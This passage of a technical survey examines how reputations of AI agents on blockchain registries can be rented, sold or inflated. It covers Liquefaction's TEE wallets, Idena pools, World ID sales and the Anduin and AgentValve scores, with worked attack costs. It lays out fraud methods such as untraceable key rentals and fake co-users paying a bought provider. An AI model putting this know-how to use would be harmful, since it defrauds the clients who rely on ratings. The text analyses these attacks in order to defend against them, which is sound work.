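### Renting out a key that nobody holds

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that does this. It uses *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that nobody outside can read or tamper with, including the machine's owner. A program in the sealed area generates the private key and keeps it there. The wallet's owner and any tenants must request signatures from the program, which signs only what its rules allow.

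The rules amount to a function that takes the person asking (*P*), the message to sign (*m*) and the current circumstances (*st*), such as what the blockchain records. It returns 1 to sign or 0 to refuse:

Γ(*P*, *m*, *st*) → {0, 1}.

A separate rule determines who may change this function. For the translation agent, the function might let a tenant sign messages to clients until Friday, prevent the owner from signing them in the meantime, and keep each from accessing the other's money. The tenant then doesn't have to trust the owner, and the owner risks the agent's reputation but not the agent itself.

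Austgen and colleagues also wrote software for sharing a soulbound token. The token doesn't move, so the ledger records no transfer and gives no direct sign that the key is in a shared wallet. The owner doesn't learn what the tenant did with the token. An issuer might try to revoke any token it could prove was for rent. To prevent this, the wallet can use proofs that convince only the prospective tenant. The issuer couldn't rely on such a proof, because the tenant could have forged it.

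Austgen and colleagues say the wallet breaks several assumptions, including that "the past account user is the current account user". Anyone who relies on an agent's past ratings makes the same assumption.

The attack is cheap. Setting up the rules for Ethereum transactions cost about five cents at October 2024 prices, and every other step the researchers priced cost less than a third of a cent. These figures exclude Ethereum's own fees. The main drawback was delay, because the wallet waits for proof that one transaction has gone through before releasing the next. The wait averaged 49 seconds with the least strict check and 17 minutes with the strictest.

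The wallet is a prototype, and its security analysis assumes that the sealed hardware works as intended, although such hardware has a history of leaks. None of the studies of agent registries reports an agent rented out in this way, but a rental designed to leave no trace would be easy to miss. Owners who trust their tenants can rent out an ERC-8004 agent without the wallet, so the wallet is most useful to strangers who want a guarantee that neither will cheat.

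### Proving that a key has no hidden restrictions

Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, in *Complete Knowledge*, propose a countermeasure that Austgen and colleagues recommend. Several researchers worked on both papers.

In an ordinary proof of knowledge, a person shows that they know a key by using it, for example to sign a message. An owner whose key is inside a sealed program can pass this test with the program's help, even though they cannot use the key freely. A proof of *complete knowledge* shows that the person could read the key in full and therefore sign anything with it.

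Kelkar and colleagues built two versions of the proof. In one, a sealed program reveals the key to its user on demand, and the hardware certifies that the program works this way. The other uses cryptocurrency-mining chips. The prover must solve a puzzle involving the key within a time limit that only such a chip can meet. Because these chips accept only unencrypted input, the prover could read the key as it enters the chip. A smart contract can check both kinds of proof, so an agent registry could in principle require one at registration.

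A single proof is valid for the life of the key, because once a person has had access to the key, nobody can guarantee that they didn't keep a copy. A tenant using the key through a sealed wallet can therefore no longer be sure of exclusive use. But the proof is only as reliable as the hardware behind it. Kelkar and colleagues note that researchers have found serious flaws, since patched, in Intel's version of sealed hardware, and that an attacker who breaks such hardware could produce false certificates.

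This defence works better for elections than for reputations. Someone who buys a vote needs exclusive use of the key, because the voter could otherwise cast a different vote. Someone who rents the translation agent's name to cheat clients only needs the signatures to work. The owner could interfere, but has little reason to while the renter keeps paying. The proof also can't stop an owner from giving the key to a friend. The proof mainly restores the distrust between strangers that the sealed wallet removes, so it should do more against expensive purchases than against short rentals.

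Kelkar and colleagues describe a related proof, in which one party shows that it has complete knowledge of two keys at once. An honest company that replaces its signing key could use such a proof to show that it controls both the old and new keys, and a registry could then carry its ratings over to the new key. But a seller could defeat this check by giving the buyer the old key as well, so the proof is most convincing when the old key still protects something that a seller would not want to share.

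### The case for personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) argues for a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a person who has not already received a credential from it. The holder can prove to any website that they have a valid credential. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and websites cannot use the credential to link a person's activity across sites, even with the issuer's help. The scheme closely resembles the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 1999.

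The case for a new credential is that existing checks are losing their value. AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and it can fake a selfie with a driving licence. Email addresses and phone numbers are too easy to get in bulk. In 2024, Adler and colleagues based their proposal on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. People can still lend out a real credential, because doing so requires neither.

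A single issuer would have too much power over people's access to online services, so Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. This still limits how many people somebody can pretend to be. With free wallets, one person can fake the translation agent's 140 ratings. If a registry recognised five issuers and allowed one rating per credential, faking them would take the credentials of at least 28 people.

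People could also use the credential to vouch for their AI agents. A marketplace could tell that several agents have the same principal, and could suspend that principal if one of the agents caused harm, without learning the principal's name. A cheated client would still need the name to sue, and the credential does not supply it. The privacy protection also makes reputation less reliable, because a principal suspended from one marketplace can start again on another with a clean record.

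Adler and colleagues treat transfer as a central problem. They would require credentials to expire, or issuers to check regularly that the original holder still has them. They warn that if people can secretly lend their credentials, "authentication farms" may help bots pass the checks, until the credential no longer indicates a real person. They expect such farms to appear if a service lets people open many verified accounts with one credential. They accept that someone with a single verified account could still hand it to an AI agent, but claim that the credential would greatly reduce the scale of deception because each person could lend out only a few accounts.

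Van Deventer (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, raised a similar objection on a mailing list about web credentials, describing a farm where people authenticate continuously on behalf of a malicious AI. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, set out to give such credentials a rigorous cryptographic basis, which should make them harder to forge. However, better cryptography would not stop such a farm, because its workers would be using genuine credentials.

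### Paid pools on Idena

Farms like these had already appeared on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give every human one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how Idena failed. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so reporting its failure goes against their interests.

Every one to three weeks, Idena required all participants to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same moment worldwide. Bots could not pass the test during the period studied, and very few people could pass it for more than one account at a time. Idena also locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller who kept a copy of the account's key could withdraw this money, which also cancelled the account's verified status, so buying keys was risky. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that these rules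 undermined the trade in accounts.

Operators then began paying people to keep passing the test. These people solved the puzzles on schedule, while the operators controlled the keys and collected the rewards. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people willing to do this. An Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts, and images from an Egyptian pool showed children taking part.

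Operators could make large profits. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work, while the median wage in Russia was an estimated $2.18 an hour. An operator who paid that wage would have spent about 55 cents on labour to collect $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues don't know what operators actually paid, because those payments took place off the blockchain.

In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join pools openly, partly to expose hidden pools. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network. The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that the operator had the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same kind of transaction at the same time. Payments between pools suggested that only 23 separate operators ran them. By May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40%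 of the network's roughly 15,000 accounts, an average of about 260 each, and three of them controlled about 19%.

The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is stronger than the evidence that they exploited the participants. Some people may have knowingly left the keys and the technical work to someone else. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most did not understand what they were giving up, because openly agreed arrangements on this scale would have led to advertising and at least a few public disputes. The distinction matters little for judging a reputation, because the operator ran the account either way.

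Idena shows that a system can repeatedly confirm that a live human is present while someone else controls the account. A registry that checked each agent's principal every fortnight could have the same problem if the verified person were willing to turn up for a fee. The 40% figure is not a forecast for agent registries, however, because Idena paid people simply for having a verified account, which gave operators a reason to collect as many as possible.

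### Reported sales of World ID accounts

World ID, from the project originally called Worldcoin, verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project. By July 2026, it had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project.

Reports of a black market appeared before Worldcoin's token launched. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) relays a Chinese news site's report that people in China, where sign-up was not available, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The project acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which real people received an incentive to sign up, but their verified IDs went to somebody else's app from the start. That was less than 0.1% of the 1.7 million sign-ups at the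 time, but it includes only the cases the project knew about.

In August 2024, police in Singapore arrested five people over a suspected trade in Worldcoin accounts and tokens. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), three of them had allegedly recruited people to sign up and then taken over their accounts for cash. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. The suspected offence was running a payment service without a licence, and police warned the public that people who sell their accounts will be liable if somebody misuses them. By September, police were investigating seven people, according to Singapore Law Watch's *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*.

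The most recent evidence is weaker. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged a black market for verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as 50 cents. If those accounts worked, a buyer could get an iris-verified account for less than the average price of a WhatsApp phone verification. But a screenshot of asking prices does not establish that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them.

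The price may also be low because the seller can take the account back. World lets people reclaim their ID by returning to an Orb for another scan, and the project presented this as a deterrent to sales. If nine out of ten sellers reclaimed their accounts before the buyers could use them, each usable account would cost an average of $5 instead of 50 cents. But a second scan does not deter someone who rents the account from a cooperative owner. The project said its precautions do not entirely prevent collusion.

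### Companies, machines and code

A registry could require each agent to belong to a registered company, which clients could sue. But companies are easy to sell. When its shares are sold, a company keeps its name, registration number and contracts, so a check of only these would not detect the sale. The company also normally keeps its debts and assets, so it still has something to lose if a client sues, but a shell company with no assets offers clients little protection.

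A reputation can also be tied to a machine. Some secure chips can issue an *attestation*, a statement about which code they are running, signed using a secret that is meant never to leave the chip. But the owner can sell the machine or let a tenant operate it remotely, as the laptop farms did for rented work accounts, and the attestation would still correctly identify the machine and its code. The Liquefaction wallet even uses secure hardware to make rentals safer for both sides.

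A fingerprint of the code or model ties the reputation to the software. It is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing identity schemes let a cheat register a valid agent, build a high reputation and then secretly swap the model. Some schemes list a model's fingerprint but rely on an outside issuer to vouch that it is correct.

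Ramil and colleagues propose combining a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour over time, a cryptographic identifier and a time-limited authorisation from a human principal. The behaviour profile is meant to expose a swapped model even if the issuer has wrongly approved it. They prove that the scheme detects tampering and resists impersonation, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the cryptography and the system.

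Fingerprints are useful against the model swaps that worried developers in the discussion of ERC-8004, but much less useful against a sale. If the translation agent's owner sells the model, instructions and data together, the fingerprint still matches, even if the buyer starts copying clients' confidential documents. But an honest owner who improves the model changes its fingerprint and may have to earn a reputation again. The human authorisation is the only one of the four parts of Ramil and colleagues' scheme that addresses a change of principal, and a willing seller could keep signing it for the buyer.

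### What agent verification certified in 2026

Most agents on ordinary websites have no verified identity. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs saw between July and September included no verified disclosure of identity. Websites can read the name that a visiting program gives, but the program's operator can choose any name.

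*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent in one week in October. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying out stolen usernames and passwords. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted across five industries that week. A website that admitted visitors based on the agent's name would have let the attackers through.

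Blocking every visitor that lacks an agent's name or hides its automation would not work either, because some genuine agents look like ordinary browsers. Pogorelec describes a personal agent that appeared on a telecom company's website as a desktop browser. It signed in for customers, passed two-step login checks and reviewed their bills. The company recognised the traffic as automated after a browser update, when nearly all of the agent's traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, while human customers took about two weeks. Meta's agent Muse also appears as a Chrome browser in Arkose's data, and none of its sessions was linked to an attack. Arkose and Cequence sell protection against bots, so they benefit if companies worry about this problem, but the marketplace attack is a clear example of impersonation.

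Digital signatures make impersonation much harder. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's key, but it doesn't identify the customer who instructed the agent. A criminal who opens an account with a well-known agent service would send requests with that service's genuine signature.

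In 2025, the payment networks Visa and Mastercard both introduced programmes to check agents that pay on behalf of cardholders. Such a programme can certify that the network recognises the agent and that a cardholder has authorised it to pay. This helps a shop decide whether to accept an order from a buying agent, but it doesn't help the wholesaler judge whether a translation agent does good work.

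*Know Your Agent* is a broader idea, modelled on banks' identity checks on their customers. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises a version from Johnny Ayers, the head of the identity company Socure. It involves establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do, keeping it accountable for its actions and continuously monitoring its behaviour. The monitoring comes closest to a check on conduct, but it only compares the agent's behaviour with approved limits, so an agent could stay within its spending limit and still deliver bad translations.

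In June 2026, PYMNTS found that the systems needed for such checks did not yet exist at scale. That February, the US standards agency NIST had started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

Other credentials link an agent to a person. Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes new World ID features meant to show that a real person is behind an agent's actions and that the same person is present across sessions. A change of person between sessions could reveal a stolen account, and perhaps a carelessly sold one. But the check might miss an account if the same person keeps turning up for it while someone else controls it, as happened with Idena participants.

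None of these schemes certifies good conduct, so a correctly signed, authorised and human-backed agent can still cheat its clients. An agent may also be harmless even though it fails the usual checks. Arkose found that 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct looked medium or high risk because of the techniques it used, yet none had links to an attack. Cequence advises websites to judge a visitor by what it does and to save extra checks for sensitive steps such as payments and changes to who controls an account.

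The table lists what a willing seller could hand over under each binding, and what might still discourage the deal.

| Reputation tied to | What a willing seller can hand over | What may discourage the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | The key, or limited use of it through sealed hardware | The seller may keep a copy, unless sealed hardware prevents it |
| Soulbound token | The key to the token's address, or limited use of that key | The buyer cannot move the token to a safer address |
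| Verified person | The verified account, and the person's help with later checks | Each person has few credentials and may be able to reclaim them |
| Registered company | The shares, along with the company's name and number | The company keeps its debts and can still be sued |
| Device or secure chip | The machine, or remote use of it | The buyer needs that particular machine or a connection to it |
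| Fingerprint of code or model | A complete copy of the software | Changing the software changes the fingerprint |

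## Proofs and simulations of ratings that resist fake identities

Because Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out symmetric scores, several research groups have designed ratings that start from one participant, usually the buyer, and proved how little fake identities can add to them. These proofs help much less when someone earns a reputation honestly and then sells the identity.

### Why a bottleneck makes fake identities useless

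Suppose trust passes only between parties who have dealt with each other, and a link between two parties carries no more trust than the money that changed hands. A fraudster with five seller accounts can record $500 of sales between any two of them. But if he has had only one honest customer, who spent $6, every chain of dealings from the rest of the market to his accounts runs through that $6 link. His accounts can receive at most $6 of trust in total, even if he opens another thousand.

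The mathematics is the same as for water in pipes. The *maximum flow* between two points is the most water that can get from one to the other when each pipe has a fixed capacity. A *cut* is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the two points, and the flow can never exceed a cut's total capacity. The fraudster can add as many pipes as he likes among his own accounts, but he has to deal with honest people to widen the pipes that lead from them to his accounts.

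*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system that limits fake votes on content such as news stories and videos. SumUp counts a vote only if it can reach a trusted collector along links between users who know each other. An attacker with 100 links to honest users can therefore cast about 100 votes on an item, however many accounts the attacker controls. In tests on networks including YouTube's and Flickr's, SumUp still collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. The limit on fake votes holds only with high probability, and it weakens if the attacker has a link close to the collector.

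*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied the idea to online shopping, using completed sales instead of friendships. Before each sale, the marketplace checks that the maximum flow between buyer and seller is at least the price. It then holds that amount of flow until the buyer gives feedback, and a complaint cancels it permanently. Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of records from five categories of eBay's British site. It would have flagged over £164,000 of auctions that ended in negative feedback, and it rarely interfered with honest sales.

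### Three scores from payment records

*Anduin*, which researchers at the payments company Circle published in November 2026, applies the idea to AI agents. It doesn't need ratings, because x402 payments are already a public record of who paid whom. The researchers collected 66.1 million of these payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. Most x402 payments use Circle's dollar token, USDC, so Circle gains if this market grows.

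The system rates a provider for a particular buyer by following chains of four parties: the buyer, a provider the buyer has already paid, another client of that provider (called a co-user), and a candidate that the co-user has paid and the buyer has not. For example, the wholesaler might pay a proofreading service that a publisher also uses, and the publisher might pay the translation agent. Each of the three links has a weight, which in the simplest version is the dollars paid over the past 90 days.

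The paper offers three scores, which combine these chains in different ways, and compares them in a small example. The buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

The *flow score* is the maximum flow from the buyer to the candidate. Every chain here begins with the same $4, so the score is 4. The score can never exceed the buyer's total spending, and many candidates reach that limit. In the researchers' data, it produced ties between several candidates for 78% of buyers.

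The *sum score* avoids many of these ties by treating each co-user separately, as if the buyer's $4 were available to each of them in full. Write *w*(*x*, *y*) for the amount *x* has paid *y*. For a buyer *b* and a co-user *c*, the strength of their connection is

bridge(*b*, *c*) = Σ min[*w*(*b*, *p*), *w*(*c*, *p*)],

summed over the providers *p* that the buyer already uses. The candidate's score is then the sum, over all co-users, of the smaller of bridge(*b*, *c*) and what the co-user has paid the candidate. In the example, the $8 co-user contributes 4 and the $1 co-user contributes 1, for a score of 5.

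The *amplified score* multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both the known provider and the candidate. There are two, which makes $8. They can share this amount unevenly, and the one who spent more can carry all of it, so the score is 8.

### Why fake clients have to spend real money

Suppose an attacker wants the system to recommend a new agent to the wholesaler. The attacker can create any number of fake clients and have them pay the new agent any amount, because the money comes back to the attacker. But the fake clients count as co-users only if they also pay a provider that the wholesaler uses, such as the proofreader, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

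*Anduin* turns this into a theorem. If the attacker's identities pay honest providers a total of *m* dollars, then under all three scores

score of the attacker's agent ≤ *m*,

regardless of how many identities there are. The proof uses the links between the buyer's known providers and the fake clients. These links form a cut, and their total capacity is at most *m*. The amplified score enlarges only the buyer's own links, so it obeys the same limit. With the sum and amplified scores, the attacker can reach the limit exactly by dividing the money among enough fakes.

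The theorem assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and its proof also assumes that no honest client has paid the attacker's agent. Both assumptions are reasonable for an agent that the attacker has just created.

An attack may still really cost less than *m*. The researchers treat the money paid to honest providers as lost, but the attacker receives a service in return. A company that needs proofreading anyway would get its fake co-users almost free if it spread its orders across their wallets.

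The theorem also limits the score but not the rank. To come first, the attacker only has to beat the best honest candidate, so a small sum is enough where honest candidates have low scores.

### The trial on 813 buyers

To see what an attack would cost in practice, the researchers froze the payment records at the start of 21 June 2026. They calculated each score from the previous 90 days of records, then checked whether it gave the top rank to the first new provider each buyer paid after that date. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made any payment in the following 30 days. The test covers the 813 of these whose first new provider already had at least two clients. On average, each had 381 candidates to choose from. The results therefore describe fewer than 1% of buyers, probably among the more active ones.

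The researchers also worked out the least an attacker would have to spend to put a new agent at the top of these buyers' lists. The main rival method counts co-users, the people who have paid both a known provider and the candidate, no matter how little. It works much like a shop's "customers who bought this also bought" feature.

| Ranking method | Buyers whose next new provider came first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
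|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified score | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |
| Sum score | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Flow score | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Count of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Count of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | not given |

The amplified score predicted buyers' choices about as well as the count of co-users and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting payments looks even safer only because one provider had received millions of them. Reaching the top ten by that count cost $848.

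The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, or about $10 each. The attacker would not need to pay that much, because a few buyers account for most of the spending. The largest had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and first place on its list cost $291, about two days of its spending. The protection is therefore weakest where an attack is most worthwhile, since an attacker who won even a modest share of that buyer's orders could recover the money quickly.

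The trial also doesn't measure quality, because it counts a ranking as correct if it predicts the buyer's choice, whether or not the buyer was pleased with the result. Payment records contain no complaints, so a payment from a cheated buyer adds as much weight as one from a satisfied buyer. Repeat orders would help distinguish the two, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

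One variant does reward repeat orders, by counting the separate days on which a client paid a provider. It made the best predictions of all, ranking the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker would have to wait to forge this record. The researchers left the variant out of the main cost comparison because waiting has no obvious price, although dealers in aged accounts do charge for it.

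### Limits on payments instead of ranks

*AgentValve* limits what a buyer can lose to a provider it has chosen, which a good ranking doesn't do. Researchers from Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs proposed the protocol in October 2026. Each agent extends a finite amount of trust, measured in money, to some of the others. An agent can pay a stranger $5 only if one or more chains of trust between them can carry $5.

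A smart contract makes the payment and, in the same step, reserves $5 of capacity on every link of the chain. No other payment can use that capacity until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. Positive feedback releases the reservation and adds $5 of direct trust from buyer to seller. Neutral feedback, or no feedback by the deadline, only releases the reservation. Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity.

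These rules closely follow Bazaar's, but Bazaar needs a marketplace operator to run it. Here, separate programs search for chains, and the contract checks what they find and enforces the rules.

Whoever sets up the system must choose a set of agents called TrustRoots. New providers have no incoming trust, so they pay a non-refundable fee and receive an equal amount of capacity from a TrustRoot. Splitting the fee among many identities buys no extra capacity. The guarantee depends on the TrustRoots being honest, so the protocol is still subject to Douceur's requirement for a central authority.

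For any division of the agents into an honest group *H* and an attacker's group *A*, the researchers proved that at any time *t*

possible loss of *H* ≤ total capacity of the links from *H* to *A*.

Every payment from an honest agent to the attacker must cross one of these links, and the reservations prevent two payments from using the same capacity. If two links of 10 units each lead into the attacker's group, honest agents can lose at most 20 units, even if the attacker's identities extend 1,000 units to one another.

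The researchers then attached up to 10,000 fake identities to two networks, one based on Ethereum payments and one artificial. The possible loss stayed at its starting level, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simple policies that trusted providers in proportion to their total positive feedback. The test shows that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but not much about existing marketplaces, because the researchers defined the simple policies so that every fake identity would add the same possible loss.

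With this protocol, approving a payment over a single direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. At the same prices, a chain of eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56, and positive feedback adds $0.015 to $0.075. On Ethereum, the protocol therefore makes sense only for larger purchases, but it might suit small ones on a cheaper network such as Base.

The protocol would also block many honest payments today. In the network based on Ethereum payments, fewer than 2% of pairs of agent owners had any chain between them. The researchers tried to send up to about $12 between 100 pairs that did have one. Only 13 payments succeeded under the strictest limits on the length and number of chains, and 50 under the loosest. In artificial networks where every agent trusted six others, nearly all payments succeeded under loose limits. The protocol may therefore work well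 in a busy market, which most agents do not yet have.

The limit applies to a single moment, not to the total that honest agents lose over time. If a victim doesn't complain before the deadline, the contract restores the capacity and the attacker can use it again. Suppose links worth *C* lead to the attacker, and victims report a share *r* of the stolen money in time. The attacker can take *C*, then (1 − *r*)*C*, then (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>*C* and so on, which adds up to

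*C*/*r*.

If victims report only half of the thefts, the attacker can take twice the supposed limit. It could then pay a $100 entry fee and steal $200, which would make fake identities profitable. The researchers acknowledge that late reports allow repeated losses and suggest different deadlines for different services.

A ranking can also draw on reports of how well agents performed, but it then depends on the people who write them. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which adapts Google's PageRank to combine how often other agents use an agent with how well it did for them. In the paper's simulation, a ring of colluding agents got 11% to 12% of the total score, compared with 14% to 17% when the ranking used popularity alone. But the simulated agents colluded only by calling one another often, and did not lie about the results. The paper's theorem also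 assumes that collusion leaves the performance data unchanged. Real colluders would presumably report that all their jobs went perfectly, and the main safeguard would be random audits of 1% to 5% of the reported relationships.

### When the attacker buys an honest provider

Neither *Anduin* nor *AgentValve* analyses the sale of an agent. The results below are inferences from their definitions, worked out with invented figures.

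Suppose the wholesaler has paid the proofreader $40. Ten other companies have each paid the proofreader $50 and the translation agent $60. For the wholesaler, the translation agent has a flow score of 40, a sum score of 10 × 40 = 400 and an amplified score of 400.

The agent's owner now sells it to a cheat for $200. The three scores stay at 40, 400 and 400, because ten honest clients have paid the agent. If the theorem applied, all three would be zero, because the cheat has paid honest providers nothing. But the theorem requires that no honest client has paid the attacker's agent, and the sale breaks that condition. To give a new agent a sum or amplified score of 400, the cheat would have to pay the proofreader $400, so buying the agent halves the cost of the attack.

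With a 90-day window, the old clients' payments stop counting toward the inherited score within three months of the sale, and an agent that has been idle for a year has no score to sell. This is an advantage over ERC-8004's average, in which old ratings count forever. But the new owner can keep the score up by attracting new clients, including ones it cheats, because their payments count too.

Buying the proofreader would be worse. The wholesaler already uses it, so buying it breaks the assumption that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. Fake clients can now pay the proofreader and get their money back. Suppose the cheat creates 100 fake clients, and each pays $40 to the proofreader and $40 to a brand-new agent. Each one adds 40 to the new agent's sum score, bringing it to 4,000, ten times the translation agent's. The new agent's amplified score is also 4,000.

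At the trial's average fee of 1.7 cents, the 200 payments cost $3.40, plus a little for funding the wallets. Another 100 fakes would double the score. The new agent would also rise in the rankings of the proofreader's other clients. A cheat who buys one popular provider can therefore use it to inflate the reputations of any number of new agents.

Only the flow score would still be capped, at the $40 the wholesaler really paid the proofreader, so on that score the new agent would tie with the translation agent instead of beating it. But the flow score put the right provider first for fewer than 5% of buyers. The two scores that predict choices well do so by counting the buyer's trust once for every co-user, which an attacker who owns a known provider can exploit.

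AgentValve's guarantee survives a sale, because it holds for every possible division into honest and dishonest agents. The sold agent simply moves from one group to the other. If the limit on losses was *C* before the sale, it becomes

*C* + (trust that honest agents had extended to the sold agent) − (trust that the sold agent had extended to the attacker).

Suppose links worth $20 already led to the cheat's other identities, and the translation agent had extended no trust to them. The ten companies had each left positive feedback on $60 of work, which gave the agent $600 of direct trust. The sale raises the limit from $20 to $620. If every victim complains in time, the cheat can take at most $600 through the agent's links. The agent cost $200, so the profit is at most $400.

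This makes AgentValve much safer than a ranking if an agent is sold. Its reservations jointly limit job size and unfinished jobs, as the break-even rule requires. Even an agent that accepts 200 orders in an hour can't steal more than $600 before the first complaint. A cheat who expects every victim to complain would therefore pay at most $600 for this agent. If victims report only half of the thefts, the cheat can steal up to $1,200, and the highest price worth paying rises to the same amount.

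The limit never takes effect if clients don't notice the harm, for instance when an agent's new owner secretly copies their documents. The clients' positive feedback then increases the trust available to the agent. The protocol also measures losses only by the size of the payment, although a leaked contract could cost a client far more than the $5 it paid for the translation.

A buyer of the agent also acquires the trust it has earned as a customer. If the translation agent has paid honest providers and been satisfied, it has outgoing links to them. The new owner can buy through those links and leave negative feedback, which destroys trust between honest agents. *AgentValve* limits this damage to a multiple of the total the attacker's agents have paid honest ones. After a sale, that total includes the previous owner's payments, which raises the limit on the damage the new owner can do.

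Post and colleagues came closest to addressing such cases in 2011, when they considered stolen passwords. A thief who takes over an account on Bazaar can defraud others only up to the limit that the account's real sales support. The same reasoning applies to an account that its owner sells or rents out. These systems treat a change of control the same as an honest seller starting to cheat, and in both cases the possible loss depends on how much trust the honest seller had built up.

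## Evidence on detecting a change of control and limiting what a reputation permits

AgentValve limits the damage after a sale whether or not anyone knows about it. A registry or client that noticed the handover could act before the first theft, for instance by giving the old ratings less weight. Most of the evidence on detecting handovers comes from browser extension stores and from taxi and delivery apps, and hardly any of it includes error rates.

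### Transfers that owners declare

Microsoft has a formal procedure for transferring ownership of an Edge browser extension. According to Microsoft's *Transfer ownership of an extension*, the owner emails the company with a reason and the details of both parties. Microsoft then asks both to confirm, and the process takes about three weeks. The procedure makes it harder to steal an extension, but a willing seller will confirm the transfer.

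Edge's store shows the previous owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so users may see no sign of a sale before they receive the buyer's first code. QuickLens users had a chance to notice the sale, because the extension's store page showed the new owner 16 days before the harmful update.

According to Mozilla's *Add-on ownership*, owners can transfer a Firefox add-on without contacting Mozilla. Chrome doesn't alert users when an extension changes owner, but Brinkmann (2024) describes an extension, Under New Management, that does.

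LayerX, a security company, examined a group of malicious extensions and found that the listed owner had often changed shortly before the harmful update. But LayerX started from extensions that had turned malicious, so its finding doesn't show how many ownership changes are harmless, and no store seems to have published that figure.

### What the ledger records, and what it misses

Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company, explains that after an ERC-8004 token is transferred, the new owner has to authorise a payment wallet, which adds a second dated entry to the ledger. An owner who only replaces a payment wallet, perhaps because its key has leaked, doesn't transfer the token, so a client's software can tell the two events apart. Brickken, whose software manages such agents, also treats them as separate operations.

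A recorded transfer is still poor evidence of a sale. Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agents, apparently to users, and Xiong and colleagues found that the platform Execution Market similarly transferred 125 of 194. If cheats had bought another 70 agents on the same network, an alarm triggered by every transfer would catch all 70, but about 99% of its alarms would be false.

Comparing the dates of ratings and transfers would work better. If all of an agent's ratings came after its last transfer, clients gave them under the current recorded owner, so the transfer is no reason to discount them. If the translation agent had 140 ratings before a transfer and none since, a client should be wary. Most newly distributed agents would pass this check, but an owner's move to a new address would still look like a sale.

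The ledger also doesn't record some handovers. The UniAgent platform keeps 1,243 agent tokens in a shared contract that links them to other assets, so control of an agent could presumably pass with the asset while the token stays where it is. Ethereum's ERC-8217, the proposal that binds an agent to a master NFT, would make some of these cases traceable. Because the link is permanent, a client could look up once which object controls an agent and then watch that object for transfers. But the controlling object can also be a contract with an administrator, and the proposal doesn't standardise who may act for the agent. The client would need to understand the binding contract's code to know what counts as a change of control.

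### Devices, selfies and test jobs

A platform that can see its users' logins can look for more signs of a sale. Sardine's *What is Account selling?* lists the typical signs that an owner has sold an account. An established account suddenly operates from a new device in another country, and its recovery email, phone number and payout details soon change. There are no failed logins beforehand, because the seller handed over the password. Sardine sells fraud detection and gives no error rates, and an honest user who emigrates could show most of the same signs. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are a new host, network address and payment wallet, which honest companies also change.

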